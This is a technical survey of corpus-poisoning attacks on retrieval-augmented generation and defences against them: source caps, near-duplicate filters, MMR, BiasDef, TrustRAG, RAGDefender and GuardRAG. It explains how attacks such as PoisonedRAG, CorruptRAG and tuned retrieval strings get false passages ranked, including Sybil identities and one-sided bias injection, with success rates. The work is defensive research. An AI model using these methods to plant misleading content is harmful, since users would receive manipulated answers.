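# Defences against retrieval manipulation in RAG systems: result diversity, anomaly monitoring and source trust weighting

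## How retrieval is manipulated in RAG systems

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages from a document collection when a question arrives, and a language model called the generator writes an answer from them. Operators use RAG because a language model on its own lacks information about events after its training and sometimes invents facts. The collection may hold Wikipedia articles, news, web pages, a company's manuals or an employee's email.

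Anyone who can add text to the collection can try to steer the answers. Adding or editing documents for this purpose is called corpus poisoning, and a poisoned passage is text that an attacker has placed in the collection. The attacker does not need to tamper with the retriever or the generator. Three defences act on retrieval: limiting how much of the result list one source or one claim can fill, monitoring queries and retrievals for anomalies, and ranking trusted sources above others when both match the question equally well. Which poisoned passages each defence can catch depends on how they get into the result list.

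### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an attack study that later work used as a baseline, takes "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. This section uses the same question to illustrate each step.

Before any question arrives, the operator uses software to split each document in the collection into passages. In one test, Zou and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 separate passages of 100 words. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The model is trained to give texts on similar subjects vectors that are close together. A database stores the vectors.

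When the question comes in, the same embedding model, or a partner trained alongside it, turns the question into a vector as well. The retriever compares that vector *q* with the vector *p* of each passage, usually by their cosine:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the question's vector were (3, 4). A passage stating that Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019 might have the vector (4, 3), which gives a score of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage about Tim Cook taking over at Apple might have the vector (4, 0), which gives 12/20, or 0.60. The retriever sorts the passages by score and passes the *k* highest, called the top-k, to the generator with the question and an instruction to answer from them. Most of the experiments below use *k* = 5. In this example,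 the generator uses the passage about Altman and answers with his name.

An attacker then adds a passage naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, with the vector (5, 12). It scores 63/65, or 0.97, and ranks first. Some systems rank by the dot product *q* · *p* without the division, which also rewards long vectors. The attacker's passage then scores 63 and the earlier one 24. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found the dot product more vulnerable because it leaves the attacker more room to optimise, but Zou and colleagues saw little difference between the two measures.

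### What similarity measures

The formula takes only two vectors. It has no term for who wrote the passage, which site it came from, whether anyone checked it or whether it is true. For example, a sentence saying that Tim Cook runs OpenAI is just as much about the company's leadership as one saying that Altman does.

Embedding models pick up some factual knowledge in training, but they lose much of what the underlying language models had. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, 2025) compared 12 embedding models with the language models they were built from. On a factuality benchmark, the embedding models typically scored 25–35% and the language models 60–70%, with a median drop of 28 percentage points. Similarity scores tended to be higher for correct completions by a statistically detectable margin, but this signal is far too weak to serve as a filter.

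Retrieval scores also reflect biases that have little to do with evidence. Using controlled pairs of documents, *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that retrievers favour short documents, early matches and literal wording over factual content. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers and found that they favour passages naming an answer the model already rates as likely, even when the passage misstates how the things it names are related. This bias would help an attacker promoting a familiar name and hinder one promoting an obscure name. It would also count against an accurate passage reporting that the familiar answer has changed.

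### The two conditions

A poisoned passage must meet two conditions, which Zou and colleagues derive from the two stages of the pipeline. It must be in the top-k results for the targeted question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the generator to produce the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

In their comparison, attacks that met only one condition rarely succeeded. Text that matched the question but asserted nothing filled the top five on all three question sets, yet the system gave the attacker's answer in only 2–6% of cases. Text tuned to steer the generator, with no regard to the retriever, never reached the top five and succeeded in 1–2%. A plain false statement on the right subject succeeded for 57% and 69% of questions on two of the sets. On the third, HotpotQA, the retriever picked up nearly all such passages unaided, and the attack worked every time. A defence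 that looks for signs of tampering with the embedding would miss these passages because they have none.

To test the full attack, Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset and added five poisoned passages per question to collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and an attacker who knew nothing about the retriever, the system gave the attacker's answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across eight generators and two levels of attacker knowledge, the success rate ranged from 74% to 99%; the figure in the abstract is 90%. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

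The set-up favoured the attacker. Five poisoned passages filled nearly all of the five retrieval places, so the generator received almost no clean text. When Zou and colleagues varied the mix, the success rate became very high only once more than three of the five passages were poisoned. But the attack still succeeded 41–43% of the time on HotpotQA when the system retrieved 50 passages (*k* = 50) and clean ones outnumbered poisoned ones by about nine to one.

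The collections also held few correct passages on each question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues, who compared 13 attacks and seven defences, added more correct passages to the same kind of collection. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3% as they added more. The high success rates in the literature therefore apply to questions on which the collection has little information, and in a company's archive or a specialist field that may be most questions.

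### One passage or many

PoisonedRAG usually inserts several passages for each question it targets. The results for that question then contain a cluster of texts that make the same claim in different words, so deleting exact duplicates did not change the attack's success rate. Of 1,000 untargeted questions, under 1% retrieved any poisoned passage, so an operator who spot-checks ordinary answers would probably see nothing wrong.

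An attack that uses only one passage per question leaves no cluster of similar passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, CorruptRAG, whose passage presents the correct answer as out of date so that the legitimate passages around it look like old information. Across three question sets and four OpenAI models, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84–98% of questions, compared with 48–83% for PoisonedRAG when it was limited to one passage. Legitimate support was limited here too, since most questions in a sample of 50 had fewer than three truly relevant passages in the top five even without an attack.

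Extra correct passages helped much less against CorruptRAG. On Natural Questions, a defence that supplied them cut the success rate of single-passage PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but cut CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct passages works when the generator in effect counts how many passages support each answer, and CorruptRAG gives the generator a reason to discount the correct ones.

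The remaining form of attack uses a single document, called a hub, that the retriever returns for an unusually large number of different queries. An early attack of this kind used meaningless strings of characters. In tests by Zou and colleagues, these strings reached the top five results almost every time but produced the attacker's answer in 1–3% of cases, because they met only the retrieval condition. They still pushed legitimate passages out of the list.

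### How cheaply an attacker can secure retrieval

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested the retrieval step by itself. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which a document carries hidden instructions for the generator, but the retrieval step is the same for a document carrying a false claim. They drew 100 questions from each of 11 standard search benchmarks and inserted one document per question. Without tuning, the document never reached the top five results. When they added a short string of words, chosen for that question by an automatic search, it reached the top five almost every time on most of the benchmarks. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but longer strings typically raised the rate above 80%.

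Better embedding models gave little protection. On a set of financial questions, the inserted item always reached the top five results with seven of the eight embedding models, and did so in 90% of cases with the eighth, OpenAI's. The search cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question on commercial services, and took a few minutes on one graphics processor for the open models that were timed.

The size of the collection made no visible difference either. The attack's success depended instead on how closely the honest passages matched the question. Chang and colleagues measure this as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best honest passage, which is the score a poisoned passage has to beat. On MS MARCO this averaged 0.82 for the questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, it averaged about 0.64 and no attack failed. This fits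 the benchmark result above, where closely matching honest passages also made it harder to get a poisoned one in.

The tests measured the near-perfect rate only on systems that rank by embeddings alone. They left out hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, and rerankers, which are second models that rescore the candidates. Strings tuned for one embedding model also often failed on another. Those tuned for one of the Qwen models worked well on others in the Qwen family but reached the top five results of OpenAI's model in only 10% of cases. Retrieving an inserted item did not always lead to a wrong answer either. With Llama 2 as the generator, a single item carrying a false claim produced the wrong answer for 58% of questions.

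### What the attacker can do, and how to count success

Every attack here requires write access, meaning the ability to add text to the collection. On the open web, posting a page is enough. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents. Anyone can add text to an email archive by sending a message to the address, and in a closed company collection the attacker may be an employee.

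Studies also differ in the access and knowledge they assume an attacker has. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, classify attackers by their access to the models and their knowledge of the data, from an outsider who sees only answers to an insider who has both. The common label "black-box" covers different levels of access. Arzanipour and colleagues use it for an attacker who can query the whole system. Zou and colleagues allow no queries to the retriever or the generator, while Chang and colleagues allow many queries to the embedding model.

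| Attack | Study | Text added per question | Knowledge of the retriever | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Zou and colleagues | five passages | none | none to the target system |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Zou and colleagues | five passages | its parameters | none to the target system |
| CorruptRAG | Zhang and colleagues | one passage | none | one, if the attacker does not know the correct answer |
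| Tuned retrieval | Chang and colleagues | one item | embeddings of any text submitted | up to 150,000 to the embedding model |

The last column matters for monitoring because rehearsing an attack leaves entries in the system's query log only when the attacker uses the live system, rather than a public embedding service or a downloaded copy of the model.

Researchers usually measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues count a success when that answer appears anywhere in the output. When they read the answers themselves, they got similar figures (in one comparison for GPT-4, 92% by reading and 97% by automatic matching). Some researchers measure success at the retrieval stage instead. Arzanipour and colleagues, for example, count poisoning as successful once any poisoned document enters the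 top-k, which can give a far higher rate than attack success rate for the same attack.

Evaluating a filter that removes suspect passages also requires its miss rate, the share of poisoned passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean passages it removes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a language model as a detector on Natural Questions. It caught 95% of passages containing blunt instructions to the generator, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, a miss rate of 90%. Its false-positive rate on clean text was 20%. If 100 CorruptRAG passages were among the collection's 2.7 million texts, a filter with those rates would remove ten of them and more than half a million clean texts.

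### Where the three defences act

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) arranges defences in layers, including controls on where documents come from, filters on retrieved candidates, and limits on what a passage can do after retrieval. Trust weighting starts in the first of these layers, when the operator records which person, site or system supplied each incoming document. During scoring, a trust weight for that source raises or lowers the document's rank. In the example with two-number vectors, the poisoned passage scored 0.97 and the honest passage 0.96, so a bonus of 0.02 for the honest passage's source would reverse their order.

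Diversity limits apply after passages are scored and before they reach the generator. They restrict which high-scoring passages may appear together, for instance by capping the number from one source. Monitoring runs alongside the pipeline and uses records of many questions, or trial queries against the stored documents, so it can find patterns that no single result list contains.

All three defences use information beyond the wording of a passage. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that attackers write poisoned documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that reads only the surface of the text relies on material they control. Attackers have less control over the recorded source, the other passages in the list and the history of queries, though how much less varies with the system. How well each defence works also depends on the type of attack. A cap on passages per source can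 remove some of five passages from one website, but it leaves a single CorruptRAG passage in place. Trust weighting can lower that passage's rank if it came from an outside source. Hubs are easiest to detect by counting how often the retriever returns each document.

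## Limiting how many results one source can fill

A retriever that ranks by similarity scores each passage independently, which is how PoisonedRAG's five passages could take nearly every place in the results. Operators can limit this by capping the number of passages from each source, deleting near-copies, or penalising passages that resemble ones already picked. These methods come from ordinary search, where they make results less repetitive.

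### Source caps

A source cap limits each source to *c* places in the top-k. The system goes down the ranked list and skips any passage whose source already has *c* places, until it has *k* passages. It needs to fetch more than *k* candidates at the start, or skipping passages will leave it with fewer than *k*.

The cap gives a guarantee that follows from counting. Suppose an attacker can publish under *m* source identities. Each identity can take at most *c* places, so together they can take at most *c* · *m*, and the list has only *k* places in total:

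attacker's places ≤ min(*k*, *c* · *m*)

With *k* = 5 and *c* = 2, an attacker can fill at most two places with one identity, four with two, and the whole list with three. With *c* = 1, the attacker needs three identities for a majority and five for the whole list. These limits hold regardless of the passages' content or how closely they match the question, because the cap only counts passages per identity.

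Limiting each source to one result would restrict an attacker with a single source identity to one retrieved passage when using PoisonedRAG, but it would not affect CorruptRAG, which needs only one passage.

Web search has used such a limit for years. In June 2019, Google announced that its top results should no longer show users more than two listings from the same site (Newcomb, 2019, *Google Is Changing Its Search Results. Here's What to Expect*). Google's current guide to its ranking systems still describes the limit, with an exception for searches where more listings from one site would be especially relevant. That exception would weaken a defence against poisoning, because attackers write their passages to be relevant.

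The change had little visible effect. The search-marketing company Moz measured results for 10,000 keywords and found that average site diversity rose from 90.23% to 90.72%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Moz* (2019). Most result lists were evidently varied already, so a cap would exclude few useful results. It would exclude more in a collection where one manual or one department holds most of the answers.

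Researchers do not appear to have published any test of a source cap against RAG poisoning. A cap limits the number of results from each source by design, but nobody seems to have measured how much this lowers attack success rates or how many useful passages it removes.

### What counts as one source

The bound is only as tight as the limit on *m*. If identities are free to create, an attacker can create one for every place in the list, and the cap has no effect. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack. How hard the attack is depends on what the operator counts as one source.

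| Unit counted as one source | What the attacker needs for one more identity | Honest material the cap also restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Named author | a new byline, if nobody checks it | the work of a prolific expert |
| Web domain | another registered domain | everything on a large shared site |
| Owner of the domain | a separate owner on record | a publisher's independent titles |
| Upload account | another account | bulk uploads through one official account |

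Domains are easy to read from a web address, but they don't reliably identify authors, because one person can register several domains and thousands of people can write on a single one. Counting each subdomain separately would make this worse, since a domain's holder can create any number of them. Google generally counts a subdomain and its root domain as the same site, but sometimes treats them as separate.

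On shared platforms, a cap on results per domain can exclude correct evidence. Many RAG systems show users which outside sources they draw on, such as Wikipedia and LinkedIn. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this by uploading large numbers of poisoned documents to those sites. A cap of two results per domain would limit the attacker to two results from each site. But if two poisoned passages outranked the honest article from the same site, the cap would exclude that article, which plain ranking might have kept.

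Counting by account would separate the attacker's uploads from other people's, and it works well where accounts are hard to get. In a company archive that ties each account to an employment record, for example, an insider has one identity unless they take over a colleague's account, so *m* stays close to 1. On a site with free registration, counting by account gives almost no protection.

An operator can cap results per account and per domain at the same time. If the attacker has *m*₁ accounts, each allowed *c*₁ places, on *m*₂ domains, each allowed *c*₂ places, the number of poisoned passages cannot exceed the smallest of *k*, *c*₁ · *m*₁ and *c*₂ · *m*₂. An attacker with fifty free accounts on one domain would still get at most *c*₂ places. Honest passages are subject to both caps too. All of these bounds assume that the recorded source is correct, and they fail if the attacker can forge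 it.

### Near-duplicate removal

Another approach compares the texts themselves, regardless of who supplied them. The simplest filter computes a short fingerprint of each text, called a hash, and deletes any text whose hash is already in the collection. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), an attack study that included this filter among its defences, describes it as common practice when operators add documents. Changing one character changes the hash, so the filter misses reworded passages such as PoisonedRAG's.

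A near-duplicate filter flags texts that differ only slightly. One common measure of similarity, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "Tim Cook leads OpenAI" and "OpenAI is run by Tim Cook" share three words out of seven, which gives 0.43. A filter set to flag pairs at 0.60 or above would miss this pair, although both sentences make the same claim.

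Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested this weakness on 500 questions. For each question they prepared two groups of six false passages supporting the same wrong answer, one group nearly identical and the other worded differently. The word-overlap filter at 0.60 caught every group of copies and none of the reworded groups.

They also tried a filter that compares embeddings, which can recognise the same content in different words. It caught more of the reworded groups but also flagged pairs of honest passages on the same topic:

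| Similarity at which the filter flags a pair | Groups of copies caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting is less usable than it looks, because the last column counts pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of passages. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs, so the filter would flag about one pair per topic at 1.8% and five or six at 12.1%. The attack in this test also varied only the wording. An attacker who varied the content of the passages would probably do better against the embedding filter.

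Removing copies may matter less than it seems, because copies are not very persuasive. Lee and Kim gave a generator, Qwen2.5-72B, ten passages per question: six false ones, two supporting the correct answer and two fillers. The generator gave the attacker's answer for 4.0% of questions when the false passages were copies, and for 22.8% when they were reworded. Both figures are far below those for PoisonedRAG, partly because Lee and Kim counted only exact matches with the attacker's answer, but they can still be compared with each other. The word-overlap filter stopped the copies but missed the more effective reworded passages.

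Near-duplicate removal can also delete the wrong text. If an attacker copies an honest page and changes one figure, the two pages are near-duplicates and the filter keeps only one. A rule that keeps the page more similar to the query lets the attacker compete for that place. Keeping the older page avoids this but also rejects genuine corrections.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) deletes nothing from the collection. It builds the result list one passage at a time and lowers the score of any candidate that resembles a passage already on the list. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced it to reduce repetition in search results and summaries. At each step the system picks the passage *d* with the highest value of

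*a* · sim(query, *d*) − (1 − *a*) · (highest similarity of *d* to a passage already picked)

The setting *a*, which many papers write as λ, lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula ranks passages only by closeness to the query, and at 0 only by how much they differ from earlier picks. The first pick has no earlier picks to be compared with, so at any setting above 0 it is the passage closest to the query.

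Take *a* = 0.7 and *k* = 3. Each poisoned passage has a query similarity of 0.90, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Honest passages have a query similarity of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.60 to each other. The similarity between a poisoned and an honest passage is 0.50. Plain ranking fills the list with three poisoned passages. MMR proceeds as follows:

| Step | Score of the next poisoned passage | Score of the next honest passage | Pick |
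|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.630 | 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.560 | poisoned |
| 2 | 0.630 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.345 | 0.560 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.410 | honest |
| 3 | 0.630 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.345 | 0.560 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.380 | honest |

Only one poisoned passage gets in. If the attacker reduces the poisoned passages' similarity to each other to 0.60, the next one scores 0.630 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.450 at step 2, which beats the honest passage's 0.410. The same scores apply at step 3, so all three poisoned passages get in. With the other numbers fixed, MMR selects one poisoned passage when their mutual similarity is above about 0.83, two when it is between 0.73 and 0.83, and three when it is below 0.73.

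The example assumes that similarity between passages is calculated with a second measure, which the original definition allows. If the system uses one cosine for everything, two passages close to the same query cannot be very far from each other. If the passages have nothing in common beyond their closeness to the query, the similarity between any two is the product of their query similarities, which is 0.81 for two poisoned passages and 0.72 for a poisoned passage and an honest one. A second poisoned passage then scores 0.387 and an honest one 0.344, so all three poisoned passages get in again. Rewording alone may not spread the passages this far, since Lee and Kim's embedding filter still flagged most of their reworded groups at 0.95.

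MMR can also let in a false passage that plain ranking would exclude. This happens when honest passages nearly repeat one another, as news reports of the same event often do, because MMR penalises their agreement as repetition. Suppose the honest passages have a query similarity of 0.80 and a mutual similarity of 0.95, while a single false passage has a query similarity of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.50 to the honest ones. Plain ranking returns three honest passages. MMR picks an honest passage first, but the next honest one then scores 0.560 − 0.285 = 0.275, and the false one takes second place with 0.490 − 0.150 = 0.340. With these numbers, any false passage with a query similarity above 0.61 would do the same.

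Carbonell and Goldstein recommended MMR for large collections with many overlapping documents, but considered plain relevance ranking very appropriate when few documents are relevant. Poisoning works best on questions that have few relevant documents.

### Tests of MMR against poisoning

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested MMR with *a* = 0.7 on two scientific collections, SciFact and NFCorpus. For each question, they added five documents that contained the question's full text. The retriever combined keyword matching with a simple form of semantic matching, and MMR chose the top ten from 50 candidates. At least one of the five documents reached the top ten for 100% of SciFact questions and 91% of NFCorpus questions, both with and without MMR.

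This result is weaker evidence against MMR than it seems. The measure records whether any poisoned document is retrieved, so it would not change if the number fell from five to one. MMR also always keeps the top-ranked candidate, and a document that repeats the question word for word will often rank first.

A second measure in the same test, nDCG, does respond to such changes. It scores a ranking from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. On SciFact the attack lowered nDCG from 0.465 to 0.183, and MMR raised it to 0.234, recovering about a fifth of the loss. On NFCorpus the attack lowered it from 0.267 to 0.160, and MMR recovered almost nothing, raising it to 0.164.

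In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) counted how many of the retrieved results were the attacker's passages. Their attack adds passages that are accurate but all favour one side of a contested question. They used 452 open-ended questions with 4,662 Wikipedia pages and set *a* to 0.5. The table shows their results for passages pushing answers in one direction; the results for the other direction were almost the same.

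| Passages added | Attacker's share of the top five, plain ranking | Attacker's share, MMR | Relevant honest share, plain ranking | Relevant honest share, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

When the attacker added ten passages, these filled an average of 4.9 of the five places under plain ranking and 1.4 under MMR. This is close to the worked example and shows that MMR can break up a group of similar passages in practice. When the attacker added a single passage, it was retrieved just as often with MMR as without it.

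With no attack, MMR nearly halved the share of relevant passages, from 0.64 to 0.34, because at *a* = 0.5 the penalty for resemblance counts as much as relevance. With one added passage, MMR was the worse choice because it left the attacker's share unchanged and more than halved the honest share. Even if every attack used ten passages, an operator who cared only about the number of relevant honest passages would gain from MMR only if attackers targeted more than about 48% of all questions (where 0.64 − 0.63 × the targeted share equals 0.34). An operator may reasonably accept the loss if a manipulated answer does much more harm than an incomplete one.

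A higher *a* would harm retrieval quality less, and the effect also depends on the collection. *ARAGOG* (Eibich, Nagpal and Fred-Ojala, 2024) compared MMR with plain retrieval on 107 questions about AI research papers, with no attack, and found no significant difference in precision (p = 0.38). Neither poisoning test varied *a*, so they do not show whether some setting would keep most of the protection with less harm to retrieval quality.

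Retrieving fewer poisoned passages also did not reduce the bias in the answers proportionally. Wu and Saxena measured how far answers moved towards the attacker's side, as a percentage of the average strength of opinion in unattacked answers. With ten poisoned passages, the shift was 132% or 203% under plain ranking, depending on the direction of the attack, and 85% or 139% under MMR. With one poisoned passage, answers moved further under MMR (89% or 124%) than under plain ranking (67% or 92%). One likely reason is that MMR removed honest passages that would have balanced the poisoned one.

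### Source, wording and viewpoint

A result list can vary in source but not in wording, as when ten newspapers print the same agency report. It can also vary in viewpoint but not in source, as when one newspaper prints opposing columns. A source cap increases the variety of sources, and near-duplicate removal increases the variety of wording. MMR uses embeddings, which mix wording, subject and opinion, so it can't control viewpoint separately.

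In Epistemic Bias Injection, an attacker can publish ten differently worded passages on ten domains, satisfying both a source cap and a word-overlap filter while filling the list with one side of an argument. Fact-checking does not help either. Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker, WikiCheck, on individual sentences from the attacker's passages and from honest ones. Of the claims it could judge, WikiCheck rated as supported 73% or 79% in the attacker's passages, depending on the side taken, and 63% in the honest ones.

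To detect one-sidedness, they assign each passage a polarisation score. They take a set of passages on the same question and find the direction *u* in which the embeddings differ most. The score of a passage *d* with embedding *E*(*d*) is its position along that direction:

PS(*d*) = *u* · *E*(*d*)

Passages for and against a proposal tend to score at opposite ends, with neutral ones in the middle. The scores agreed closely with ratings by GPT-5.2 (a rank correlation of 0.896), but Wu and Saxena did not compare them with human ratings. It is also unclear how large a shift would change a reader's mind.

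Their defence, BiasDef, uses this score on an enlarged set of candidates:

1. The filter calculates the query similarity and polarisation score of every candidate.
2. It tries different similarity thresholds, starting from the top. For each one it compares the polarisation scores above the threshold with those below it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.
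3. It chooses the threshold where the difference peaks and marks the passages above it as suspect.
4. It clears suspects whose polarisation scores look like those of the other candidates, and adds passages whose embeddings lie close to the remaining suspects.
5. It removes the suspects and returns the five most relevant passages left.

For example, if 90% of the passages above a threshold favour a proposal and 40% of those below it do, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. If the shares were 50% and 40%, it would be only 0.02. BiasDef thus looks for a group of passages that match the question unusually well and lean unusually far to one side.

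BiasDef kept more relevant passages than MMR. With no attack, they made up 0.56 of the top five under BiasDef, compared with 0.34 under MMR and 0.64 under plain ranking. When the attacker added ten passages, relevant passages made up 0.49 of BiasDef's top five and the attacker's passages made up 0.20. The shift in answers fell to 29% or 22%, depending on direction. When the attacker added only one passage, its average share was 0.04, although the design does not require a lone passage to stand out. The filter took an average of 465 milliseconds.

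Wu and Saxena tested BiasDef against the attack for which they had designed it. A lone passage got past the filter in 26–29% of cases when it was both highly relevant and strongly one-sided, and in 86–93% when it lacked either property. These more moderate passages probably influence answers less, but an attacker could use several of them. BiasDef also accounts for only one axis of disagreement, while many debates have more.

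Viewpoint balance is the wrong aim for some questions. "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" has one correct answer, and a filter could mistake agreement among the most relevant passages for manipulation. On a contested policy, results that give only one side are a flaw even if nobody attacked the collection. An operator who wants to control viewpoint therefore needs a way to tell the two kinds of question apart before the filter runs.

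## Removing groups of passages that look alike

MMR still selects the first of several similar passages. Stricter filters treat unusual similarity as a sign of coordination and remove the whole group. An attacker who wants five passages for one question usually asks one language model to write all five in support of the same answer. Legitimate passages on that question come from different authors with different purposes, so their embeddings should lie further apart.

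In the attacks that researchers test most often, poisoned passages resemble one another more than they resemble honest ones. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 combinations of question and attack, using three attacks and three question sets. In 896 of them, the poisoned passages lay closer to one another than to the honest ones. In 862, a clustering algorithm put every poisoned passage from the results into the same group. The filters differ mainly in how they decide which passages belong to that group, and in what they do to the results when there has been no attack.

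### Splitting the results in two

TrustRAG is a two-stage defence that runs between the retriever and the generator. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, designed its first stage to break up attacks that use several passages:

1. The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups. It starts with two centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
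2. The filter checks how tightly each group is packed, and treats a dense group as suspect.
3. It compares the wording of the passages within the suspect group. If the wording overlaps heavily too, it removes the group. Otherwise it keeps the passages for the second stage.

Step 3 measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the texts, and it ranges from 0 to 1. "Tim Cook leads OpenAI" and "Tim Cook now runs OpenAI" share three words in order and have nine words in total, so they score 6/9, or 0.67. "Tim Cook leads OpenAI" and "Altman has led OpenAI since 2019" share one word and have ten in total, so they score 2/10, or 0.20.

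Step 3 is there because k-means always returns two groups, even when there was no attack. If only one of the five passages is poisoned, the tighter group may well be the honest one. Zhou and colleagues found that, without the overlap check, the filter sometimes removed honest passages in this situation.

They tested the defence against PoisonedRAG with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. The attack success rates on Natural Questions were:

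| Poisoned passages among the five results | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |

The first stage works well against two or more poisoned passages but helps little against one. With GPT-4o as the generator, it lowered the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 39% to 35% on Natural Questions and left it at 24% on MS MARCO.

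In the top row, where all five results were poisoned, the system with the first stage alone still answered 67% of questions correctly. Llama answered 70% correctly with no retrieval, so it was probably answering from memory after the filter had removed most or all of the results. That is better than repeating the attacker's answer, but the operator loses the benefit of retrieval for those questions.

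The second stage explicitly relies on the model's memory. The generator writes down what it remembers about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, discards conflicting information, and chooses which source to use. This stage reduced the success rate of a single passage from 50% to 9%. The tested models could answer between 38% and 80% of the questions in the three sets without retrieval. A model's memory would contain far less about a company's internal records, so the second stage would have less to compare the passages with.

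With no attack, the first stage changed accuracy by anywhere from −6 to +2 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. It took about 1.4 times as long as an undefended system, and both stages together took a little over twice as long.

### Estimating how many passages to remove

RAGDefender, described in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), makes no extra calls to a language model. It first estimates how many of the passages are poisoned, then chooses which ones to remove.

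For questions that a single passage can answer, the filter divides the passages into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each passage on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It also lists the most distinctive frequent words in the results and counts how many passages contain more than half of those words. If at most half of the passages do, the filter uses the size of the smaller cluster as its estimate of how many passages come from the attacker. If more than half do, it treats the attacker's passages as the majority and uses the size of the larger cluster.

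Suppose four of five passages are poisoned and the clusters contain four and one. The four poisoned passages share most of the listed words, and four is more than half of five, so the filter estimates that four passages are poisoned. It then ranks all pairs of passages by similarity and keeps the top six, the number of pairs that four passages can form. Each poisoned passage appears in three of these pairs and the honest one in none. The filter removes the four that appear most and passes the honest one to the generator.

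The filter uses a different estimate for questions that require facts from several passages, because poisoned passages for these questions vary more. It calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others. It counts a passage as suspect if its mean is above the average for the whole list and its median is above the list's median.

RAGDefender's main result comes from a test on Natural Questions with four poisoned passages for every honest one. With Google's Gemini as the generator, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate from 89% to 2%. Two earlier defences, which both use a language model to examine the passages, cut it to 24% and 69%. RAGDefender also ran 12 times as fast as RobustRAG, the slower of the two.

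The test matches the design assumption by Kim and colleagues that every poisoned passage ranks above the honest ones and that at least one honest passage is present. The formula for single-passage questions always gives an estimate of one or more, because each of the two clusters contains at least one passage. Taken literally, the formula removes at least one passage in five from every result list, including lists that haven't been attacked.

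### Searching more widely first

Before clustering, GuardRAG retrieves extra passages and removes near-duplicates. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, it fetched ten candidates instead of the usual five, to bring in more honest passages for comparison. When two passages had a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it kept only the higher-ranked one.

The filter sets a new clustering boundary for each question. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and places the boundary at the midpoint of the largest jump. Suppose five poisoned passages have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.30, 0.30, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, and five honest ones have 0.60, 0.60, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72. The largest jump is from 0.35 to 0.60, so the boundary is 0.475. Hierarchical clustering then merges groups if the average distance between them is below the boundary. If the midpoint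 exceeds a fixed cap, the filter sets the boundary to zero and groups nothing.

Each cluster of three or more passages gets a suspicion score:

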